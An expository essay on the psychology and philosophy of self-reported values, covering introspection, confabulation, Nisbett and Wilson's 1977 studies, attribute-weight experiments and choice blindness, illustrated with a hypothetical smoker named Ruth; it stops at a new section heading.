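# How well people can report their own values: the evidence from choice blindness, conflicting valuation systems and priming

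## What does it mean to report one's own values?

A report of one's own values is an answer to a question such as "What matters most to you?" or "Which of these would you rather have?" According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), surveys in psychology and the social sciences rely on these answers as their main evidence about attitudes. Economists have traditionally distrusted such answers and looked instead at what people buy. Since the 1970s psychologists have argued over how much people know about how their own minds work. The argument is hard to follow without distinguishing the several meanings of "preference", "value" and "unreliable".

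### Preferences, values and three ways to find them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "A prefers X to Y". "Subjective" here means that the preference belongs to someone. A value is something broader that a person holds important across many choices, such as health or loyalty. Someone who values health will tend to prefer a flat on a street with less traffic, but she may still take a different one because she also cares about rent and the distance to her mother's house.

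Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer that health matters to her more than anything else, then buys a packet of cigarettes on the way home. That evening she thinks it over and wishes she did not want them. Many smokers are like Ruth. Beshears, Choi and colleagues, in *How are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), cite American figures published in 2002: 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had tried and failed to quit in the previous year, stopping for at least a day.

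A person's *stated preference* (or stated value) is what she says she wants or holds important when asked, such as what Ruth told the interviewer. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking of options that an observer infers from her choices. Judging by the packet, Ruth ranks cigarettes above the money and above whatever health she expects to lose by smoking. Her *considered value* is what she would endorse after adequate information and reflection.

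In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. If he was right, Ruth prefers the cigarettes and anything she says to the contrary is false. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences. Most now treat a preference as a state of mind and choices as evidence of it, which can mislead. Beshears and colleagues argue that behaviour reflects a person's true interests mixed with misinformation, inattention, short-sighted impulses and errors of analysis. Their example is a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares. She may want the risk, or she may not know she is taking one, since workers in surveys on average rate their employer's stock as safer than a diversified fund. The same economists are wary of inferring true interests from choices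 that marketing has shaped, or from choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times, and the choice to smoke is of both kinds.

Considered value is harder to identify because nobody observes it directly. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He then asked which conditions are ideal. For Ruth, they presumably include knowing the medical risks. It is less clear whether they include being free of craving when she decides. Without craving, she might find the choice easy, but she would also have a weaker understanding of what giving up is like.

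Ruth's evening wish to be rid of her craving is a fairly good clue to her considered value, but she could have the wish without the value. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in a 1971 paper, distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. In a passage quoted in course notes from Pomona College, he writes that his "unwilling addict" can meaningfully describe the force that moves him to take the drug as "a force other than his own". Ruth might well say the same of her craving. But lecture notes from MIT (2010) question whether second-order desires are special, with an example from Jeanette Kennett in which someone wants to want strawberries because it would be socially useful. Ruth may likewise wish her craving away because her new colleagues hate the smell, in which case the wish is real but has little to do with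 health.

### Where the answer comes from

One possible source of Ruth's answer is *introspection*, which means learning about one's own mental states in a way that outside observers cannot. Seeing one's angry face in a mirror does not count, because anyone else in the room could learn the same thing by looking at it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection lists three minimal conditions. The process must yield judgments about the mind, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is going on there now or was a moment ago. Philosophers disagree about further conditions, such as whether introspection has to detect a state that already existed. *Introspection* (Sackur, 2026) defines it more loosely as the ability to access one's own mental life, and contrasts it with perception, which connects a person with the world.

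When Ruth says "Health matters most to me," she is making a claim about a lasting concern, which she supposes she had last year and will have next year. Because of the condition about time, she can learn at most what she thinks and feels about health during the interview through introspection in the strict sense. She has to remember or infer the rest.

She bases some of that inference on her own behaviour. A person may conclude that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it, which is how her neighbour would reach the same conclusion. The psychologist Daryl Bem built a theory of self-knowledge, called self-perception theory, on this idea. It holds that people infer their attitudes from their behaviour only to the extent that their internal cues are "weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald, 1975). When Ruth craves a cigarette, she has a strong internal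 cue and doesn't need to infer that she wants one. But her internal cues about whether health matters more to her than her work may well be faint.

*Confabulation* is sincerely giving a false account of one's own reasons or actions. Suppose Ruth says, and believes, that she bought cigarettes because she had had a hard day, when in fact the display behind the till prompted her. People with some neurological disorders confabulate, and so do healthy people. In choice blindness, for example, people fail to report that the outcome in front of them is not the option they chose, and they often give reasons for choosing it. If the hard day really had been the cause, Ruth's explanation would have been true, and therefore not confabulation, even if she had only guessed. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a person reached it by introspection.

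### Five ways for the report to go wrong

Suppose that something is amiss with Ruth's statement that health matters most to her. At least five different things could have happened.

She may know that she cares more about her pleasures than about her health, but say otherwise because the interviewer is a nurse. A researcher can look for this by giving her less reason to hide the truth, for example by making the answers anonymous or by sending an interviewer who smokes. If her answer changes, concealment is a likely explanation. But concealment is seldom easy to separate from a lack of self-knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection points out that, in research on racial prejudice, a wish not to look racist would lead people to deny prejudice whether or not they had accurate knowledge of it.

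Ruth may be unable to discover by introspection what matters most to her, even though it governs much of what she does. Many philosophers accept that some beliefs and desires are unconscious in this way. To show this in Ruth's case, a researcher would need a measure of her values that did not depend on her own report, but philosophers do not generally accept any tractable measure of attitudes as overriding what the person says. (Medicine has the same problem with pain.) The evidence would therefore be indirect, consisting of a pattern in Ruth's responses that predicts her conduct better than her words do and that persists when she has nothing to gain by concealment.

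Ruth may infer her values wrongly from her own behaviour. She runs three times a week and concludes that she must care a great deal about health, when she actually runs because her friends do. Her answer should then depend on which behaviour she has in mind, so health should rise in her ranking if she is reminded of the running and fall if she is reminded of the packet in her bag. A stranger judging Ruth's values from the same reminders should shift in the same direction. This error often goes together with an inability to observe one's values, since a person who could see them plainly would have little reason to infer them from her behaviour.

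Ruth may have no settled value to report, perhaps because she has never had to rank health against her work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences classifies the gaps in incomplete preferences. Some gaps are uniquely resolvable, which means the person already has a full ranking that she hasn't observed and could uncover with enough reflection. Others are multiply resolvable, which means they could close in several ways and nothing yet determines which. A few are irresolvable because the person cannot compare the alternatives, as when someone cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. If Ruth's gap is multiply resolvable or irresolvable, no earlier ranking exists for her answer to match. She may then form one while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference. An answer that changes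 with the wording or order of the questions would be a sign of this. It seems odd to call such an answer false. If Ruth makes up her mind as she speaks and sticks to it, health does matter most to her from then on, and she is mistaken only in thinking that it always did.

Or she may have several values, of which her report expresses one. Beshears and colleagues set out a small model in which one person has two competing sets of preferences. She gives full weight to whatever happens now and multiplies whatever happens *t* periods later by βδ*ᵗ*. They set β at ½ and δ at 1, so that everything in the future counts for half. Let giving up smoking cost Ruth 4 units of misery when she does it and bring her 6 units of benefit one period afterwards. If someone asks her in January about giving up in March, both lie in the future and she halves both:

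−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1

She is in favour. When March comes, the misery is immediate and she halves only the benefit:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She goes on smoking, but her January answer was an honest and accurate report of what she preferred in January. To tell whether someone has two conflicting values or no settled value, a researcher would check whether their answers follow a regular pattern. A person with two values should favour giving up whenever the choice is distant and resist whenever it is close, while the answers of a person with no settled value should vary with the phrasing of the question. The test is imperfect because phrasing can also bring one value or the other to mind.

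### Knowing what and knowing why

A person can know that she wants a cigarette without knowing what made her want it. Many famous experiments test only people's knowledge of causes. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made perhaps the best-known case against introspection. They questioned people's knowledge of the causes of their attitudes and behaviour, but thought people could know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection observes that many experiments in this tradition depend on that assumption, because researchers accept what participants say they like while testing participants' beliefs about why they like it. Large errors in such an experiment leave open whether people know what they prefer.

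The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people confabulate their attitudes as well as the causes of them. Suppose Ruth says she picked a brand because she judged it the mildest, but she never made that judgment. She is then wrong about both why she chose the brand and what she thought of it.

When people say "Health matters most to me", they usually mean partly that health influences their choices more than other things do. That is a claim about what causes their choices, whereas "I want a cigarette" makes no claim about causes. So the evidence that people misjudge causes, however strong or weak it is, should worry someone who asks about values more than someone who asks which of two jams tastes better.

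### Unreliable compared with what?

Whether people's reports of their values count as unreliable can depend on the standard of comparison. The lowest standard is chance. If a survey asks people to pick their most important value from a list of ten, a random pick will be right one time in ten. If people picked correctly four times in ten, they would do far better than chance but still be wrong more often than right.

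A harder standard is an informed observer, such as Ruth's sister, who knows her habits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person has privileged access if she is in a better position than anyone else to know her own mental states. She can still be wrong about them. Crispin Wright described a person taking her turn with a kaleidoscope. The others in the room do best to ask her what it shows, though she may be colour-blind and not know it. Wright thought that self-knowledge must differ from this in some respects, but the example fits the view of some philosophers that introspection is a kind of detection.

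Nisbett and Wilson relied on the observer standard. When outsiders guessed the same causes that participants named, Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had no special access and were reasoning as the outsiders did. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that using agreement this way confounds the test. Ruth and her sister might both correctly answer "health", Ruth because she looked inward and her sister because she reasoned well from what she knew. Their agreement would not show that Ruth had merely reasoned too. It would be stronger evidence if an observer did better than Ruth.

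Economists more often compare what a person says with what she later chooses, and by that standard Ruth's report fails because her purchase contradicts it. But the mismatch alone does not show which was the mistake. If health is her considered value, her report was accurate and she erred in making the purchase. Beshears and colleagues do not take self-reports at face value, but they want any successful model of decision-making to explain the reports as well as the behaviour, and they note that a wish to send signals to others can drive both.

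The interviewer could also ask again in a month. A different answer might mean that the first was a guess, or that Ruth has since changed her mind. The same answer would show that her report is stable, but she could be hiding her real priorities both times.

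## Do people know what caused their choices?

People can usually explain why they took a job, but few can explain how they recalled their mother's maiden name. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people don't observe the mental process in either case, and that they can explain taking the job so easily only because they already have ideas about why anyone takes a job. If they are right, Ruth's claim that health drives her choices is a guess, much like one her neighbour could make about her.

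### The argument of 1977

The first premise is that people often miss things that influenced them. In the best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and, under the guise of a consumer survey, asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

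In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning the relevant pair doubled the chance of the expected answer (here, Tide), from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

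People also said they were influenced by things that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without the description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said that it added to the impact. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that their own forecasts of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

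Errors alone do not show where people's explanations come from, because a person might simply introspect badly. To show that, Nisbett and Wilson needed their second premise, that people explain their own responses just as outsiders would. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. Five facts varied from reader to reader: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and would later meet the reader. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and said how each fact had affected each rating. Other women, the observers, saw no file and only said how such a fact would affect their opinion of someone.

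The two groups gave very similar answers. Across the five facts, the correlation between readers' reports and observers' predictions was 0.89 for liking, 0.84 for sympathy, 0.99 for intelligence and 0.77 for flexibility. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories about what makes people like or admire one another.

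Such theories can be right. On intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts, and the observers' predictions correlated 0.98. On the other three ratings, the readers showed almost no accuracy, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report a cause accurately when it is easy to notice and sounds plausible. If a stranger punches a man, for example, the man knows why he dislikes the stranger. But Nisbett and Wilson wanted to credit people with awareness of a cause only when their reports were more accurate than the predictions of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

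The objection in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* implies that agreement between the two groups is weak evidence of a common source when both are right. Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence, because readers who had looked inward and misread what they found would have had no particular reason to err in the same direction as women who had never opened the file.

### Was position ever a reason?

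The stocking study has drawn much of the criticism. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to participants. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, develop Smith and Miller's point about position. Shoppers tend to examine goods one at a time from left to right, and these shoppers did. A shopper might follow the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this one". Because all four pairs are identical, her preference moves to each new pair and ends with the one on the right. She compared quality at every step, so "quality" is a true answer when she is asked why she chose that pair. Position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one seen on Thursday. It would be odd to say that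 the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person's choice.

The rule is a conjecture, since nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used it, although Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that people might hold off from choosing early items out of a habit of shopping around. If the conjecture is right, the shoppers didn't misreport their reasons, but they still didn't know that their choice depended on how the pairs were arranged. They thought the right-hand pair was better when it wasn't, and many of them would have picked a different pair if someone had turned the table round. Similarly, someone who prefers the flat she saw on Thursday to the one she saw on Monday should want to know if she would have preferred Monday's had she seen them in the reverse order.

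*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking case, makes a similar distinction. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which a person may be able to introspect, with the psychological causes of that process. It also argues that they mistake reasoning about a past decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. On this view, the shoppers were wrong about causes that introspection could not have revealed to them.

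The stockings were identical, so nobody had a reason to prefer one pair, and any answer that cited a difference between them had to be false. The study therefore shows how people explain a choice when there is no good reason for it, but not how well they would report a good reason if they had one, for example if three of the pairs had holes in them.

### Averages, delays and a claim that is hard to test

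Smith and Miller also criticized the statistics. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found what they considered clear evidence that readers did have access to their own mental processes. The design itself also has a weakness, because Nisbett and Bellows compared averages. If the spilled coffee made half the readers like the applicant two points more and the other half two points less, and every reader reported her own reaction correctly, the average effect and the average report would both be zero. An observer who guessed "no effect" would match the readers' average perfectly while being wrong about every reader. The experimenters also couldn't have checked any individual reader's report, because each reader saw only one version of the file and nobody knows how much she would have liked the applicant without the coffee.

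The low correlations are also weaker evidence against people's accuracy than they seem. Each is based on only five facts, and a correlation across five points must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Values such as 0.11 and −0.31 are compatible with both no accuracy and a fair amount of it.

Other critics have said the questions came too late. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in a 1980 paper that people can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to while they work on a task, but may reconstruct their reasons if asked afterwards why they did something. Newell and Shanks likewise want researchers to measure awareness during the choice, or as soon after it as possible. The delay does little to explain the stocking result, since the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as the shopper had announced her choice. The objection matters more for one of Nisbett's earlier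 studies, in which insomniacs explained only at the end of the experiment why they had fallen asleep faster or slower on particular nights.

Smith and Miller's most serious objection was that nothing could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position. Nisbett and Wilson did propose testing whether people report more accurately than observers. But in the same paper they accepted that people sometimes will, and attributed this to private knowledge of facts, such as what a person was attending to or how she has reacted in the past, rather than to access to the process itself. Since they could explain greater accuracy in this way, it is hard to see what result would have counted against them.

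People sometimes identify the causes of their choices more accurately than observers do. Newell and Shanks cite three studies from the 1980s that found this, and conclude from a much wider review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. That conclusion may be too strong. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for such influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) accept that nobody has shown that an *intelligent* unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences.

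### Inferring an attitude from what one has done

Bem's self-perception theory fits easily with Nisbett and Wilson's position, and they quoted him in support of the observer standard.

Bem's main evidence comes from experiments in which people write an essay against their own opinion. Those whom the experimenter forces or pays well to write it keep their opinion, while those who believe they wrote freely tend to move towards the essay's position. Leon Festinger had explained this by cognitive dissonance. In his view, people feel uncomfortable when they have argued without good reason for something they reject, and changing their minds relieves the discomfort. On Bem's account, the writer can change her mind without any discomfort. She reasons, as a stranger would, that she argued for the position and nobody made her, so she presumably believes some of it.

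In 1970, Bem and McConnell asked people who had written the essay what they had thought a week earlier. Those whose opinions had shifted said they had thought the same all along, while a control group remembered their old opinions correctly. If the writers had felt a conflict and resolved it, one might expect them to have noticed the change. Goethals and Reckman found an even larger effect in 1973. They recorded high-school students' opinions on busing children to achieve racial integration, then put the students in small discussion groups with another student whom they had secretly given arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing turned against it. When asked to recall their original opinion, and warned that the experimenters would check, they remembered, on average, having been against it.

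The students may really have opposed busing by the end of the discussion and reported that accurately, but they misremembered their earlier opinions. Someone who says that health has always come first may likewise be assuming that their past values matched their present ones.

### Patients with a divided brain

Vivid examples of invented explanations come from people whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. It also receives what appears on the right side of the visual field and directs the right hand, while the right hemisphere does the same for the left side. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right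 hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow, but his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snowy scene. He explained without hesitation that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

Gazzaniga concluded that everyone's left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does. The patient shows that someone can give a false explanation fluently and sincerely, without any sense of guessing, but his case says little about how often other people do it. His speaking hemisphere received no information about the snow, whereas the two halves of an intact brain exchange information all the time, so the true cause may well be available to the half that speaks. Such patients are also few, and had long histories of epilepsy before their operations. Showing that other people make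 up explanations in the same way would require separate evidence that the real cause was unavailable to them.

### Fitting weights to choices

A fairer test would use choices for which people do have reasons, establish each person's reasons, and compare them with what that person says. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which reports five studies with 1,144 Americans. In three of the studies, 723 people made choices and then reported how they had made them. The 421 people in the other two studies were observers.

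Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. For homes to rent, the attributes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. For films, they included plot, dialogue and cinematography. The experimenters varied the attributes from one choice to the next so they could estimate how much each one influenced each person's choices, which they call the attribute weight.

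In the standard model, the value of an option is the sum of each weight multiplied by the option's score on that attribute:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Scores run from 0 to 1 and weights from −1 to 1, with negative weights for attributes the person dislikes. Suppose Ruth is comparing two flats and only three attributes matter to her.

| | Ruth's weight | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
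| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Traffic | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Flat A: (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.2) − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.36

Flat B: (0.8 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.9) − (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45

Ruth should lean towards B. The model allows for some inconsistency, so it gives her a probability of choosing B, which rises as the gap between the two values widens. A computer then looks for the weights that best account for the 100 choices she actually made.

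People do not always add everything up in this way, and Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. Ruth might go by size alone and take flat A. She might treat every attribute she cares about as equally important, which gives A a value of 0.3 and B 1.2, so she takes B. Or she might keep her weights but ignore how large the differences are, noting only which flat has more of each thing. Flat A then scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for having more space and more traffic, flat B scores 0.2 for the better kitchen, and she takes A. The shortcuts combine with one another and with the full sum to give six possible methods. Only 40% of people used the full sum, so earlier researchers, who had assumed that everyone did, probably misjudged how much people knew. When Morris and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated choosers with preset weights, it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

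After the last choice, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said which shortcuts they had used. The researchers then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones.

| Study | Choices | People | Mean correlation | Same, without people who used one attribute | Whole method correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
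| 1B | Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| 2 | Real films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

These correlations are high, at least for homes. A correlation would stay high even if someone got the pattern right but exaggerated every weight, so the researchers also measured the distance between reported and fitted weights. On the scale from −1 to 1, this distance averaged 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films. People were worse at describing their method. Between a third and a half got it entirely right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing.

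About half of the people in the housing studies relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, which accounts for many of the best scores. But leaving these people out lowers the averages only slightly, as the table shows. The researchers also checked whether people scored well partly by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers counted only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the mean correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

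### What observers and experts made of it

Nisbett and Wilson would have asked whether an outsider could answer as accurately as the chooser. Morris and colleagues matched each observer with one of the original choosers. The observer saw which option the chooser had taken in each of the 100 pairs, then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

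The choosers still did better than the observers. Their mean correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and by 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. Observers therefore learned a good deal about what a person wanted in a home by watching her make 100 choices, but less than she could report herself. For films, the choosers' reports explained about five times as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did.

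This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard for awareness, but it does not prove that the choosers were introspecting. Someone may have known for years that she hates small homes and reported that belief without noticing anything while choosing. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation, because people with more experience of renting or of films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who were demographically similar to their chooser. The second check is rather weak, since two women of the same age and race may disagree completely about kitchens. A better control, which Nisbett and Wilson suggested in 1977, is to ask people for their weights before they see any of the options. If those answers predicted the fitted weights as well as the reports given after choosing, the choosers would have been drawing on standing beliefs about themselves. Either result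 could satisfy an interviewer who only wants to know what Ruth values.

Specialists did not expect these findings. Morris and colleagues described the housing task to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to forecast the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. But the same experts predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right, so they were not simply too pessimistic about self-knowledge in general.

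The conditions made the participants' task easier in several ways. The experimenters listed the attributes in a table, so participants did not have to work out which considerations were relevant. Outside the laboratory, people may find it harder to notice the influence of an attribute that nobody has spelled out. Participants also had to wait seven seconds before each choice and were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report on it. The researchers excluded roughly a quarter of the people they recruited, including those who failed comprehension questions or said they had paid little attention. This makes sense for learning what careful people can know, but a survey has to include careless people too. People may also weigh attributes differently when choosing among a hundred imaginary homes than when they have a deposit at stake.

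Even among the participants who remained, accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither a reasoning test nor questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves predicted who would be accurate.

By contrast, a study of food choice suggests that people often don't know what drove their choices. In *What You Bring to the Table*, an undergraduate thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between foods that varied on nine attributes and then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute estimated to have influenced their choices most, when guessing would give about 11%. But each person made just 27 choices. Morris and colleagues used 100, because their simulations showed that they needed a large number to measure one person's weights properly. With so few choices, the estimate of a person's top attribute may be wrong even when their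 own answer is right. Food choices may also be harder to introspect about than housing choices, but this study cannot separate the two explanations.

### Motives people might prefer not to have

People may be less frank, or less self-aware, about how much they care for others than about how much they care about kitchens. In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, Carlson and colleagues asked 2,191 people in five experiments how much they wanted various outcomes, only some of which involved benefits to others. They then compared the answers with the preferences revealed by people's choices. The reports correlated strongly with the choices, and people again described their own motives better than observers could.

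In two of the experiments, the researchers shifted people's social preferences and asked about them again, and the reports changed accordingly. This is evidence against the idea that people merely repeat a fixed theory of themselves, since a woman who always calls herself generous would have given the same answer both times.

They also found that people whose motives didn't match their own standards tended to distort their reports of how much they wanted to benefit others. Reports can still correlate strongly with actual motives if people who care more generally report caring more, even when many of them misstate how much. A charity could therefore learn a lot about which of its supporters care most by asking them, but it should be warier of taking their stated level of concern at face value.

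### Can people learn to introspect?

Some of the wide variation in accuracy between people might come from where they direct their attention. In a well-known vision experiment, viewers counting the passes in a basketball game often fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk through the players. In a 2023 preprint, *Invisible gorillas in the mind*, Morris suggests that people may likewise overlook mental processes they could observe because they are attending to something else, and that training might help. Many psychotherapists already work on a similar assumption when they teach patients to notice the thoughts that come before a bad decision.

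Morris and colleagues present this as something to test. They did not train anyone, and they told all the choosers to attend to how they were choosing, so the results cannot show whether that instruction helped. A direct experiment would guide some people's attention inward while they choose, give others no guidance, and compare their accuracy. If the guidance improved accuracy, that would also be evidence that people were introspecting, provided that it did not simply give them better theories about themselves.

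### Considerations and circumstances

Much of the disagreement between the 1977 and 2025 findings can be explained by what people had to report. Nisbett and Wilson asked about circumstances that hardly anyone would treat as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table or a word learned earlier in the session. In most of their studies, each person met only one version of the situation and so could not compare it with another. Morris and colleagues asked about considerations that people could see and were deliberately trading off across a hundred choices. People can know quite well how much weight they gave to size relative to traffic and have no idea that the order of viewing made the difference.

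The two groups of observers also had different tasks. For the job applicant, observers had to match an average, which they could do using shared ideas about what makes people likeable. For homes and films, they had to describe one individual, whose tastes might be unusual, so that person's private knowledge could give them a much larger advantage over observers.

A partial replication of the job-applicant study suggests that whether people know what caused a judgment also depends on how they reached it. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, found that participants lacked access to what had determined their judgments only when they had been forming an impression as they read, not when they had been memorising the material. One possible reason is that people who are memorising have to work out their opinion when asked, with the facts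 in mind, whereas people who form an impression as they read may remember the opinion but forget what produced it.

Later researchers extended Nisbett and Wilson's programme to choice blindness, where the experimenter secretly swaps the chosen option, and to the reasons people give for moral judgments. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would best connect the programme with the work on weights. Morris and colleagues describe one version, which would use subtle visual cues known to change how people weigh attributes and test whether people can report the change. If they can, their knowledge goes beyond the considerations they set out to weigh. Until someone tries it, the safer assumption is that Ruth can say roughly how much traffic matters to her in choosing a flat, but won't mention that she took the quiet one partly because the agent showed it last. To test whether the order affected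 her choice, the agent would have to vary the order of the viewings.

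## What happens when people are shown a choice they did not make?

In most of their studies, Nisbett and Wilson compared averages, so they could seldom show that a particular person had given a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, borrowed a method from stage magic that can show this. They asked people to choose between two photographs, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the rejected one, and asked them why they had chosen the photograph they were now shown. Because the researchers knew which photograph each person had picked, they could tell when someone was giving reasons for a choice she had not made.

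### The face experiment

Johansson and colleagues told 120 people in Sweden that they were studying choice and facial attractiveness. Each person saw 15 pairs of black-and-white photographs of women and pointed to the more attractive face in each. Some had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had unlimited time. After six of the choices, the experimenter handed the participant what was supposed to be the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. Three of these were manipulated trials, in which the photograph showed the face the participant had just rejected.

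The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a copy of the opposite face hidden behind it. When the participant pointed to one, he laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, using his sleeve to cover the one she had chosen. The card was out of sight for about two seconds. He made this switch on the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs.

Two participants noticed the trick because the experimenter made a mistake. The other 118 completed 354 manipulated trials and reacted at the time on 46 of them, a concurrent detection rate of 13%. The researchers counted generously, including any sign that a participant thought something had gone wrong.

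An interview at the end added cases of retrospective detection. The experimenters first asked whether anything had seemed odd, and later explained the trick and asked whether participants had noticed anything like it. Those who said yes looked through their photographs and picked out the ones they thought had been switched. Counting these cases raises the total to 26%. That figure is an upper bound, because it includes people who also picked photographs they really had chosen, and some correct picks may have been guesses. The first question alone would have added only one case. The interview also cannot separate people who noticed at the time and kept quiet from people who became suspicious only when they heard about the trick.

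Both percentages are also inflated because participants who catch one switch start looking for others. When the researchers excluded every trial after a participant's first detection, the detection rate fell significantly.

To check whether participants missed the switches because the faces were hard to tell apart, the researchers used one set of pairs that raters had scored 5.7 out of 10 for similarity and another that scored 3.4. Participants detected the switches no more often with the less similar pairs. In an earlier computer version with men's faces, the 18 participants missed 63% of the switches even though an eye-tracker confirmed that they looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

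Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described a hypothetical study that used it to participants who had voiced no suspicion. Of those who had never noticed a switch, 84% said they would notice one in such a study.

### Reasons for choosing a rejected face

People in a study by Johansson and colleagues explained choices they had not made in much the same way as choices they had made. Raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which ones followed a switch. They found no difference in how often people failed to give a reason, how much they laughed, or whether they spoke in the past or present tense. The explanations of switched choices were about as long as the others, and just as detailed, emotional and confident. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5% of those explanations.

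Some of the reasons fit only the face the participant had rejected. The researchers give the example of someone who chose a blonde woman and then said it was for her dark hair. In his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, Johansson (2006) gives the example of earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing. These reasons must be confabulation, since the chosen woman did not have the feature mentioned. Others fit only the original choice, as when a participant praises a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. The participant evidently remembered something about the woman she chose, but the smile may not have been what attracted her, so Johansson and colleagues go too far in calling this an unquestionable case of truthful report. Many other reasons, such as having a nice face, could apply to either woman.

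Johansson and colleagues also suggest that if people explain real and switched choices in the same way, they may make up their reasons for the real ones too. But the raters mostly compared how people spoke, and people can say false things as fluently as true ones. A witness who misremembers the colour of a car may describe it with complete confidence. The comparison is good evidence that listeners can't use confidence or detail to tell whether a reason is true, but it doesn't show how often people's reasons for their real choices are false.

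### Jam and tea

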